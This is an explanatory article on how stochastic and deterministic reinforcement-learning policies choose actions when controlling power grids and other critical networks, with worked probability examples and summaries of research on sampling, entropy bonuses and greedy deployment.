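# Stochastic policies in reinforcement learning and the control of what an agent will do in safety-critical networks

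## Learned policies in the control of power, telecom and transport networks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to improve later scores. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, whereas a stochastic policy gives probabilities over the actions, and the agent draws an action at random according to them. In most recent work, a neural network, a large mathematical function whose parameters come from training, computes the action or the probabilities.

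In 2019 RTE, the company that runs the French transmission grid, launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which agents operate a simulated grid. Other groups have trained agents for internet traffic, mobile networks, railways and airspace. The operator, the person or organisation that runs such a network, is accountable for what happens on it and so needs some idea of what an agent will do before it acts.

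### The decision loop on a power grid

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to local distribution grids, along lines that meet at substations. An agent controlling such a grid might check it every five minutes and choose whether to do nothing, reconfigure a substation or disconnect a transmission line. This is a simplified version of the task in Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator. In the full task, which *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes at length, the agent can also change the output of generators and the charging of batteries.

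The *state* is the complete condition of the grid at one moment: which elements connect to which, how much power each line carries, what every generator produces and every load consumes. The *observation* is the part of the state that the agent receives. The two differ whenever something is hidden from the agent, though many papers treat them as the same. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 edition of the grid challenge in which the observation includes line loadings, announced outages and a one-hour forecast. The simulator also draws a schedule of sudden line outages, which is part of the state but which the agent never sees.

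An *action* is one of the choices open to the agent at a step, such as opening a line or reconfiguring a substation. Each substation has two busbars, conductors to which its lines, generators and loads attach. Moving some of these elements to the other busbar splits the substation into two electrical nodes, which changes the routes that power takes. This costs almost nothing, whereas changing a power station's output costs money. The difficulty is the number of options. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) calculate in *RL2Grid* that a substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 55 possible reconfigurations; on larger grids, a single substation can have more than 65,000.

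After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number from a formula that the designer has written. In RL2Grid, a benchmark that its makers developed with grid operators, the formula is

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{survive}} + \beta R_{\text{overload}} + \eta R_{\text{cost}}.$$

The survival term adds a constant for every step the grid stays up. The overload term adds up the spare capacity on the lines and falls as lines exceed their limits. The cost term subtracts a penalty for energy losses and for paid changes to generators. The designer chooses the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$.

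The agent's goal is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away (a little over eight hours) counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Because wind, demand and outages vary by chance, training aims for the highest average return.

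An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end. RL2Grid's episodes last a month (8,640 five-minute steps if the month has 30 days), while those of the 2026 challenge last a week. An episode ends early if the grid collapses, for instance because a load or generator loses its connection.

Together, these pieces form a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include items such as the number of steps a line has already spent overloaded. Chance can enter through the environment, in $p$, and separately through the policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the agent picks $a$ in state $s$.

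Suppose that at 14:00 one line carries 104% of its limit. Under the rules of the 2026 challenge, automatic protection disconnects a line after three consecutive overloaded steps, or immediately if it exceeds 200% of its limit. The agent splits a nearby substation. The simulator solves the power-flow equations, and at 14:05 the line is at 93%, while a neighbouring line has risen from 70% to 88%. The agent receives its reward and chooses its next action, but it cannot change that substation for another three steps.

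Training repeats this loop over many simulated episodes and adjusts the neural network's parameters to favour behaviour that produced a higher return. No one tells the agent what the right action at 14:00 was. The designer sets the reward, the available actions and the training scenarios, but controls nothing else directly.

### Controllers that engineers write

The engineer of a conventional controller either writes the rule or writes constraints and an objective and lets a solver find the best action. Krame Kadurha and colleagues built a controller of this kind for the 2026 challenge, on a simulated grid with 186 lines and 62 generators. While no line exceeds 90% of its limit, the controller mostly does routine tasks, such as returning power stations to their economic schedule. Once a line exceeds 90%, it forecasts what will happen if it does nothing. If some line would reach 130%, it gathers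 candidate actions, partly from a library of 907 substation layouts, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and ranks them with a formula. The formula weights squared overload at least 200 times as heavily as squared spare capacity.

Somebody chose each of those numbers, so an engineer can trace an action back to a threshold, a formula or a simulated forecast. But an operator would have to run the simulations to know in advance what the controller would do at 14:00. One rule, which deliberately keeps certain lines disconnected, skips the simulated check.

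In local tests the controller completed 706 of 764 episodes, compared with 152 for doing nothing, and it later completed 189 of the 208 episodes in the challenge's final test. Some of this success depends on a quirk of the benchmark. The simulator cancels an attack on a region if one of the region's attackable lines is already out of service, so the controller keeps lines disconnected. Without this trick, it completed 679 episodes in the local tests. Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried a learned policy in place of the simulated comparison, and it performed worse after training than before. They limit this finding to the models they tested.

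The usual argument for learned policies is speed and scale. No known method is efficient in general at finding the best layout for a whole grid, and van der Sar and colleagues note that many optimisation methods are slow, cover only a few substations, simplify the physics or consider a single moment without its consequences. A trained neural network responds quickly because most of the computing is done during training. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, describes traditional control-room tools as robust but possibly too slow for changing a grid's layout in real time. The 2026 controller weakens the argument from speed, at least on this benchmark, because 99% of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds. It reaches this speed by searching a restricted set of actions, so it may miss better ones.

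### The same loop elsewhere, and how errors spread

In internet congestion control, the agent observes throughput, delay and lost packets and sets the congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit. In radio resource allocation, the agent divides limited wireless capacity among competing parts of a system. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) studies trained agents for both tasks. An agent for train rescheduling would observe train positions and delays and change a train's speed, path or platform. In airspace sectorisation, the agent splits or merges sectors, the blocks of airspace that individual teams of controllers manage, as traffic and staffing change.

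These tasks are difficult partly because an action has effects far from where the agent takes it. When a power line opens, its power moves to the remaining lines, and if one of those overloads and trips, its power moves on in turn. On 4 November 2006 the German grid company E.ON Netz switched off a double-circuit line between Conneforde and Diele to let a ship pass. Lines across northern Germany tripped, the European grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost supply, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. The company had planned the switching properly for the following night. The official *Interim Report* (2006) found that it then changed the time, told the neighbouring grid companies very late and did not check that the system would remain secure. Switching off a line is an ordinary manoeuvre, and the agent in the running example can take the same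 kind of action every five minutes.

*28 April 2025 Blackout*, a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, attributes the blackout in Spain and Portugal to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control, which led to a rapid rise in voltage and a cascade of generators disconnecting. The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), the blackout left a population of nearly 60 million without electricity, and the last supplies returned after about 17 hours. An agent that acts every five minutes could have acted at most once during the cascade, so it would have had no chance to correct a mistake. The standard benchmarks would not have prepared it for this event either, because the simulator in the grid competitions handles voltage control itself.

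Events unfold more slowly on railways, but the parts of the network depend on each other just as much. On a dense timetable, one local change of plan can delay trains across the whole system for hours. In congestion control on data networks, the damage is usually milder, though a sender that transmits too fast fills queues that other senders share.

### What operators decide today

*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, gives the best available description of the work of controlling these networks, because they wrote it with organisations that do that work: the grid companies RTE and TenneT, the German and Swiss railways, and NAV Portugal, which manages Portuguese air traffic.

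Grid engineers rely heavily on simulation and have little automated help. When a line is at risk of overloading, they use their experience to choose a remedy, test it in a simulator and try another if it fails. They must also keep the grid secure against the loss of any single element, a standard known as N−1. Every decision has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If protection will disconnect a line at 14:15 and the remedy takes five minutes, the engineer has until 14:10 to decide. Some remedies take so long to work that the engineer must commit to them while the problem is still only a forecast.

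Railway dispatchers have minutes to respond to an accident or a technical failure, and from minutes to a few hours for lesser disruptions. Air traffic supervisors decide on sectors up to one or two hours ahead when they can foresee the need, such as for planned military activity. When a colleague falls ill or a neighbouring sector overloads, they decide within minutes. They have no integrated decision-support system and piece together information from several platforms.

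Mussi and colleagues found that decisions in the three sectors closely resemble one another. The set of possible actions is very large and mixes discrete choices with continuous settings, and forecasts are uncertain. Several parties must coordinate despite conflicting objectives. For example, an extra aircraft in an airspace sector adds capacity but also increases the controller's workload. Each of these features makes it harder to specify the correct action for every situation in advance.

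AI tools have begun to enter control rooms, mainly as advisers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It presents several options with evidence for and against each, and the engineer chooses one. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that American utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

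Much of the further European work takes place within AI4REALNET, a research project with a budget of just under €4 million that began in October 2023 and ends in March 2027. Its partners include RTE, TenneT and several universities, and the 2026 grid challenge is named after it. The project uses three open simulators: Grid2Op for power, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's summary of results up to September 2025, lists three arrangements the project wants to support: full human control, humans and AI learning from each other, and full control by AI. The project has also drawn up 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios. Mussi and colleagues, many of whom belong to the project, want final decisions to remain under human supervision, with the option of returning to manual control. They concede that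 it is an open question how far people can really oversee such systems.

### Randomness and specification

An operator may call a learned policy unpredictable for either of two reasons, which need different remedies. The policy may be random, so that the agent can act differently when it receives the same observation twice. Or the action may be one that no engineer specified and that no one can predict without running the neural network.

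The distinction matters in practice because, as Zangooei and colleagues observe, agents in communication networks mostly run without randomness after training. They also point out that reinforcement learning has no predefined correct action for a given state to check the agent's output against. This is true whether or not the agent chooses its actions at random.

Whether a policy acts randomly is separate from whether a person specified what it does. A grid engineer could write a rule that checks two substation layouts and then picks one by coin toss. The result is random, but the engineer has specified everything about the rule, including the odds. A neural network that always outputs its top-scoring action is not random. If it opens a line in response to one observation, it will open that line every time it receives the same observation, even though no one decided that the line should open.

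## How a stochastic policy draws an action

### One decision, step by step

In the running example, the agent splits a substation at 14:00 to relieve an overloaded line. If it follows a stochastic policy, this choice depends partly on a random number.

Malik (2026) describes a grid agent of this type in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. A neural network takes in the observation as a list of numbers and multiplies them by weights learned in training. It adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function and repeats the process over several layers. The last layer gives one raw score, a logit, for each available action. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and has no unit.

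Suppose that only three actions are available at 14:00, and that the logits are 2.0 for doing nothing, 1.0 for splitting the substation and −3.0 for opening a line. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of action $a_i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that defaults to 1. At a temperature of 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.05, which add to 10.16. Dividing each by the total gives 72.7% for doing nothing, 26.8% for splitting the substation and 0.49% for opening a line.

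The computer then generates a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The three probabilities, laid end to end, divide this range into three parts. The agent does nothing if the number is at most 0.727, splits the substation if it is between 0.727 and 0.995, and opens a line if it is above 0.995. With the same observation, neural network and probabilities, a number of 0.41 would lead the agent to do nothing, 0.84 to split the substation, and 0.997 to open a line.

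Computers usually generate the random numbers behind each draw from a starting value, the seed, so an engineer who has kept the seed and the observations can replay the draw afterwards. This is useful for investigating an incident, but it helps an operator much less beforehand, because nobody knows yet what the agent will observe.

Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logit for doing nothing is 5 higher than the logit for opening a line, so doing nothing is $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely. A low temperature stretches these differences and concentrates probability on the top action, while a high one shrinks them and evens out the probabilities.

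| Temperature | Do nothing | Split substation | Open line | Line opened at least once in 288 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.004% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.49% | 76% |
| 2 | 59.2% | 35.9% | 4.9% | over 99.99% |

### Rare actions over many draws

The last column assumes an agent that draws once every five minutes, or 288 times a day, with the same three probabilities each time. If an action has probability $p$ at each draw, the chance that it occurs at least once in $n$ draws is

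$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ = 0.0049 and $n$ = 288, an action that looks negligible at any single step has about a 76% chance of being drawn at least once in a day. Halving the temperature reduces the daily chance to about 1.1%, but over a 30-day month the chance is still about 29%.

The 76% only illustrates the arithmetic, because real probabilities change with the observation. If $p_t$ is the probability at step $t$, the chance of at least one occurrence is $1-\prod_t(1-p_t)$. A few hours when the network is stressed can therefore contribute most of the risk. The number of draws matters as much as the probabilities. If the operator consulted the policy on only 20 steps a day, the chance of opening a line would be about 9% at a temperature of 1.

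Softmax cannot remove the risk altogether, because $e^z$ is greater than zero for every finite $z$, so an action keeps some probability however low its logit. To bring the chance of opening a line below 1% over a month, training would have to lower its logit from −3.0 to about −11.4, with the other two unchanged. In practice, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the exponential to zero once a logit lies about 104 below the top one, but engineers should not treat this accident of the number format as a safeguard. Masking does remove forbidden actions, by giving them zero probability before the draw.

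Large action sets, such as the 65,000 or more reconfigurations of some substations, make the problem worse. If a neural network scores one action 10 points above each of 65,000 others, each of the others is about 22,000 times less likely than the top-scoring action, but together they take about 75% of the probability and leave it with 25%. An operator who looked only at the ranking would badly misjudge how such an agent behaves.

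### Continuous actions

For actions that are quantities, such as how far to raise a power station's output, a common policy uses a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The neural network computes the mean, training also sets the standard deviation (the width of the curve), and the agent draws a number from the distribution.

Suppose the largest increase a generator can make in one step is scaled to 1.0, and the policy is a Gaussian with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The limit is two standard deviations above the mean, so 2.3% of draws exceed it, or six to seven draws a day. Halving the standard deviation reduces the share to about 0.003%. As with softmax, the probability never reaches zero, because a Gaussian has no upper bound.

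The generator cannot carry out an order above 1.0, so something has to happen to those draws. One solution is clipping, which replaces every draw above the limit with the limit itself. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, give the resulting distribution for limits $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Between the limits it is the original bell curve. At each limit sits a lump of probability equal to the tail that lay beyond it:

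$$P(a = \beta) = 1 - \Pi(\beta \mid s),$$

where $\Pi(\beta \mid s)$ is the probability of a draw below $\beta$. In the example, the agent orders the maximum increase in 2.3% of draws, although orders just below the maximum are rare. If the mean moved to 1.2, almost 98% of orders would be exactly 1.0.

The other usual solution is squashing. The agent draws a number $u$ from the Gaussian and uses $a = \tanh(u)$, where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function whose values always lie between −1 and 1. To centre the action on 0.8, the Gaussian's mean has to be about 1.10. If its standard deviation is still 0.1, the top 2.3% of draws become actions between 0.86 and 1.0, and none lands on the limit. Because tanh compresses large numbers most, it can also crowd probability towards the limits. *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces* (2024) describes this distortion.

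Squashing changes the formula for the probability density too, and training has to allow for this:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \log \mathcal{N}(u; \mu, \sigma^2) - \log\left(1 - \tanh^2 u\right).$$

The textbook by Bista (2026), *Reinforcement Learning*, lists leaving out the second term as a common bug.

Trained policies can end up near their limits far more often than the example suggests. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a clipped Gaussian to train a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles to walk. Almost 88% of the muscle commands were exactly at a limit, mainly because training had moved the means outside the permitted range. When the researchers set the random spread to zero on the same states, 82% of the commands were still at a limit. Squashed policies can also end up near their limits. In a different policy, trained with tanh, *Beyond Distributions*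 (2025) found 46.4% of draws in the flat ends of the curve, where the action's magnitude is above about 0.97.

These percentages for walking will not carry over to dispatching power stations, but the same mechanism applies to any bounded quantity that a policy draws from a Gaussian. Both methods guarantee only that each order stays within its own range, so an increase of exactly 1.0 may be within the generator's range and still overload a line.

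Small probabilities also add up across the parts of one action. If an agent set 62 generators at once, each with an independent 2.3% chance of exceeding its limit, at least one would exceed it on about 76% of steps. He et al. measured the same effect in their tanh runs with an ordinary entropy bonus. Only 3.9% of individual draws fell outside a wide outer limit, but 95.9% of steps had at least one such draw among their 80.

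### Why training uses random actions

An agent learns the consequences of an action by taking it. If it never splits a particular substation during training, it receives no reward reflecting the effect of that split, and it may settle for a worse remedy. Random draws make the agent try different actions, which is called exploration. In a simulator, the only drawback of exploration is the computing time it takes.

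The mathematics of a large family of training methods depends on the probabilities as well. These methods adjust the parameters $\theta$ of the neural network to raise the average return, $J(\theta)$. They need the gradient of $J$, the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest. If the agent always took the action with the highest logit, a tiny change to the parameters would usually leave every action the same, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere. Probabilities change smoothly, and they give the policy gradient:

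$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; G\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many episodes that the agent plays with its current policy, and $G$ is the return of an episode. Training makes the actions in high-return episodes more likely and those in low-return episodes less likely.

Bista derives the formula by writing the probability of a whole episode as a product of factors, some from the policy and some from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain $\theta$. The designer can therefore run the power-flow simulator, record the returns and apply the formula without an equation for how a blackout depends on the neural network's parameters.

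Using the return $G$ makes learning noisy, because one lucky episode makes all of its actions more likely, including the bad ones. Most methods replace $G$ with an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the average outcome from that state. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) do this in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* by subtracting a learned estimate of the state's value from the return.

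Suppose the agent in the grid example splits the substation, the result is one unit better than average, and training adjusts the three logits directly with a step size of 1. The logit of the chosen action rises by one minus its probability, from 1.0 to 1.73. Each of the others falls by its own probability, so doing nothing drops from 2.0 to 1.27 and opening a line drops by only 0.005. Splitting the substation now has a probability of 61%. The probability of opening a line rises slightly, from 0.49% to 0.53%, even though the agent learned nothing about that action, because the logit for doing nothing, previously the most likely action, fell much further.

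Averaged over the agent's draws, the push on an action's softmax logit equals the action's probability times its advantage. The push against a harmful action therefore weakens as the action becomes rarer. At a probability of 0.49%, it is about 148 times weaker than the push that doing nothing would receive for an equally bad outcome. Training can keep widening the gap between good and bad actions, but more and more slowly, and it always stops after a finite number of steps. Real neural networks are more complicated because they share parameters across all observations, so an update for one situation can raise or lower the logits in another.

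For continuous actions, some methods train a deterministic policy instead of a stochastic one, using a second neural network that estimates the value of each action. Bista notes that these methods usually need noise from outside the policy to explore.

### Entropy bonuses

The policy gradient tends to reduce randomness as training proceeds. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that, without a countermeasure, this loss of exploration is hard to control and the policy may settle too early on an inferior solution. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026), a study of agents that schedule factory jobs, reports that one action can become so dominant in a sufficiently trained agent that the agent almost always draws it, and that schedules were about as long with random draws as without. This is reassuring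 about average performance, but it is weaker evidence about rare, harmful actions, which a comparison of schedule lengths could easily miss.

The usual countermeasure is an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities:

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The entropy $H$ of the policy's action probabilities is zero if one action has all the probability and highest if all actions are equally likely. The probabilities in the grid example have an entropy of 0.61, and the maximum for three actions is 1.10. Mnih and colleagues add $\beta \nabla_\theta H$ to the policy gradient, with a weight $\beta$ set by the designer. They report that this improved exploration by discouraging early commitment to poor deterministic policies, and they credit the idea to a 1991 paper by Williams and Peng.

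The entropy bonus raises the logit of any action whose surprise, $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, is greater than the entropy. Opening a line has a surprise of 5.32 and the entropy is 0.61, so the bonus raises the probability of opening the line whether doing so is harmless or disastrous, and only the reward can counteract this increase.

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, go further and make entropy part of the goal itself. Their agent maximises the sum of

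$$r(s_t, a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))$$

over time. Confusingly, they call the weight $\alpha$ the temperature. It belongs to the training objective, whereas the $T$ in the softmax formula rescales logits that already exist. The two are related, though. For a fixed set of actions, the best policy under this objective is a softmax over the actions' long-term values (with future entropy included), and $\alpha$ takes the place of $T$. An action worth $5\alpha$ less than the best one keeps 1/148 of its probability. Some chance of a bad action is then part of what the designer asked for, and further training will not remove it.

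Haarnoja and colleagues say this helps the agent explore more widely while abandoning clearly unpromising options, and lets it give equal probability to actions that look equally good. On a grid, such an agent might pick one of two equally good substation layouts at random, which would do the grid no harm but would make the agent harder for control-room staff to follow. Their algorithm can also adjust $\alpha$ automatically to hold the average entropy at a target, so the designer chooses the overall amount of randomness but not how it is distributed across observations. An average over many observations can hide a risky spread of probabilities in a few of them.

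He and colleagues identified a side effect of the ordinary entropy bonus for Gaussian policies. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its standard deviation, so the bonus constantly pushes the policy towards a wider curve and does nothing to keep the mean within limits. With tanh squashing, 71% of muscle commands lay within 5% of a limit under this bonus, compared with 30% without a bonus and 19% with a corrected bonus based on the entropy of the squashed action. The policy without a bonus scored highest on the walking task, at about 16,000 points against 13,800 with the ordinary bonus. On a second task, in which a simulated dog has to stand, the policies with the ordinary bonus and with no bonus scored about the same, and the policy with the corrected bonus beat both. These scores are only suggestive because each setting had three training runs, but they are some evidence against adding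 a bonus by default.

### Epsilon-greedy choice in Q-learning

In Q-learning, the randomness comes from the rule for choosing actions. The neural network outputs estimates of $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, not probabilities. To explore, the agent follows an epsilon-greedy rule: with probability $1-\varepsilon$ it takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks uniformly at random from all actions. Mnih and colleagues used both approaches in one paper, with a softmax output for their policy-gradient agent and an epsilon-greedy rule for their Q-learning agents.

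With $\varepsilon$ at 5% and three actions, an agent that prefers to do nothing would open a line in 1.7% of its draws, even if it estimated that doing so would be catastrophic, because the random pick ignores its estimates. Over 288 draws, the chance of at least one opening is about 99%. However, the designer knows the probability of a random pick exactly and can remove the randomness by setting $\varepsilon$ to zero, without changing what the neural network has learned. In a softmax policy, by contrast, the probabilities result from training and differ for every observation.

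Some agents apply softmax to their estimates of $Q$. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* gives an example in which, at a temperature of 1, an action worth two units less than another is chosen about 14% as often. These odds reflect estimated returns. The logits of a policy-gradient agent are not estimates of anything, so an operator should not read a probability of 0.49% as a judgement about whether opening the line is safe.

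### Language models

Agents built on language models use the same formula. The neural network computes a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. An instruction, such as a command to open a line, therefore takes many draws, and small probabilities accumulate. If each of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of sending the text in an unwanted direction, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Developers often switch off the random draw after training, according to *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Entropy bonuses have the same flaw here as on the grid. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the ordinary bonus favours surprising tokens even when the text they lead to fails an automatic check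 of the answer, and it proposes a bonus tied to the result of that check.

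## Running a trained policy without sampling

Engineers usually train an agent with random draws and switch the draws off before deployment. If the actions are discrete, the deployed agent takes the one with the highest logit, which is also the most probable one, a rule called greedy choice or argmax. If the actions are quantities, the agent uses the mean of its Gaussian. In the running example, an agent that opened a line in 0.49% of its draws would now do nothing every time it received the 14:00 observation, and its order to the generator would always be 0.8.

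Zangooei and colleagues explain why agents in systems and networking mostly run without sampling. Some are trained with methods such as Q-learning, which produce a deterministic policy once exploration ends. The rest learn action probabilities, and their developers pick the most probable action so that decisions are reproducible and predictable. In *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) note the same practice in standard software libraries. They argue that stochastic controllers typically lack the reliability, safety and traceability that vehicles and industrial plants need.

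Greedy action selection makes individual decisions reproducible. An engineer can feed a saved observation back into the neural network and get the same action without needing the random seed. The engineer can also make up an observation, such as the same grid with one line at 110% of its limit, and get a single action instead of a set of probabilities. Whole episodes will still differ because wind, demand and outages vary.

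Turning off sampling also removes a source of loss. *Evidence Acquisition and Stopping via Lattice Distillation* (2026), a paper on agents that decide which evidence to gather, bounds the average loss from sampling actions from a softmax over their costs. With temperature $T$ and $n$ actions, the loss is at most $T \log n$ per step, even if the agent has learned the costs perfectly. At a temperature of 1, the bound is 1.1 units of cost for three actions and 11.1 for 65,000.

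### The gap between the trained and the deployed policy

Training scores the agent with its random draws, so the deterministic policy that the operator deploys is not the one that training optimised. Montenegro and colleagues analyse the difference for continuous actions. They treat a stochastic policy as a deterministic policy $\mu_\theta$ with noise added:

$$a = \mu_\theta(s) + \epsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\epsilon] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2\right] \le d\sigma^2$$

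Here $d$ is the number of quantities in the action and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The agent draws new noise at every step. A Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation fits this model. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero switches off the noise.

Let $J_A(\theta)$ be the average return with noise and $J_D(\theta)$ the average return of the same parameters without it. The analysis assumes that a small change in an action can change the return only in proportion, by at most $L_t$ times the size of the change at step $t$. The average size of the noise is at most $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so adding up the steps gives

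$$|J_D(\theta) - J_A(\theta)| \le L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma, \qquad L = \sum_t L_t.$$

If training finds the best parameters for the noisy policy, running that policy without noise falls short of the best deterministic policy by at most $2L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. The factor of two arises because the proof bounds the difference between a policy's noisy and noise-free versions twice, once for the best deterministic policy and once for the best noisy policy. Montenegro and colleagues also construct a problem in which the shortfall is at least $0.28L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, so a better proof could improve the constant but not remove the dependence on noise.

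With a $\sigma$ of 0.1, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is 0.1 for one generator and 0.79 for 62. The constant $L$ is harder to estimate. It can grow like $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, whereas returns built from rewards between −1 and 1 must lie between −100 and 100. The bound can therefore exceed the largest possible gap, and it is more useful for identifying what widens the gap than for predicting its size. The assumption of proportional effects is also doubtful on a power grid, where a slightly larger order can push a line over the threshold at which protection disconnects it.

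Training with less noise narrows the performance gap between the noisy policy and its deterministic version, but it slows learning. With fixed noise, halving the permitted error relative to the best noisy policy multiplies the bound on the number of training episodes by about 8. If the error is measured against the best deterministic policy, the noise has to shrink along with the error, and halving the error multiplies the bound by about 32 under extra smoothness assumptions or 128 without them. Montenegro and colleagues present these rates as proof that training can reach the best deterministic policy, not as a method for choosing the noise level $\sigma$.

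Their experiments show this trade-off. They trained simple linear policies to move three simulated bodies, a swimmer, a hopper and a cheetah, with $\sigma^2$ set to five values between 0.01 and 100. The gap between noisy and noise-free returns grew with the noise. The best deployed policies came from intermediate values of $\sigma^2$, which were 1 for the swimmer and 10 for the hopper and cheetah. The best value depends on the task and how its actions are scaled, so a grid designer would have to repeat the search.

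The same analysis applies when the agent instead adds noise to the policy's parameters at the start of each training episode and then acts deterministically until the episode ends. The bound has the same form, but $d$ becomes the number of parameters, which is a serious drawback for a large neural network. This method did better on the swimmer and worse on the other two bodies.

In practice, designers seldom hold the noise fixed. In *Convergence Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods with Dynamic Stochasticity*, Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2025) study two ways of changing it during training. The first lowers the noise in phases on a preset schedule, and they prove that it converges to the best deterministic policy. The second, which is common practice, learns the noise level along with the policy's other parameters. In theory it needs fewer episodes, but the proof requires stronger assumptions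 and guarantees convergence only to the best stochastic policy, not to the best deterministic policy, which is the one the operator would deploy.

Switching off the noise can also break a limit that the agent respected in training. Suppose a designer caps average energy losses and the trained policy just meets the cap. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use the fact that each average cost can shift by up to $L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ when the noise goes. For the combined objective the bound is

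$$(1 + \lVert\lambda\rVert_1)\,L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma,$$

where the multipliers $\lambda$ are the weights that training places on the limits. The bound is looser if the limits carry heavy weights. A designer can leave a margin by training against a tighter cap than the real one.

### When the most probable action performs worse

These bounds do not cover discrete actions such as splitting a substation, where there is no small amount of noise to remove. Always taking the most probable action can change the agent's behaviour completely. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured the effect on eight simple video games that generate new levels automatically. He trained six agents per game with a standard policy-gradient method and ran each one with and without sampling on levels it had not seen in training. The table gives average scores for five of the games.

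| Game | Random draws from the policy | Most probable action | Uniformly random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Heist | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 |
| Coinrun | 5.72 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Starpilot | 18.35 | 17.89 | 1.67 |
| Fruitbot | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |

In Miner, agents that scored five times as much as random play when sampling their actions scored below random play in all six runs when they always chose the most probable action. In Fruitbot, this greedy choice scored higher than sampling in all six runs, so no single correction factor can convert between sampled and greedy scores.

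Keshari suggests that greedy choice commits the agent to the most probable action even when its lead is narrow, so the agent can repeat a failing sequence that a random draw would eventually interrupt. He did not isolate this mechanism, but he did test a rival explanation, that greedy choice fails when a policy divides its probability among equivalent actions. For example, if a policy gives 40% to doing nothing and 20% to each of three nearly identical substation splits, greedy choice does nothing even though the splits total 60%. Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent game actions before choosing the most probable kind. This changed the kind of action on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, but the scores in both games stayed below those of random play.

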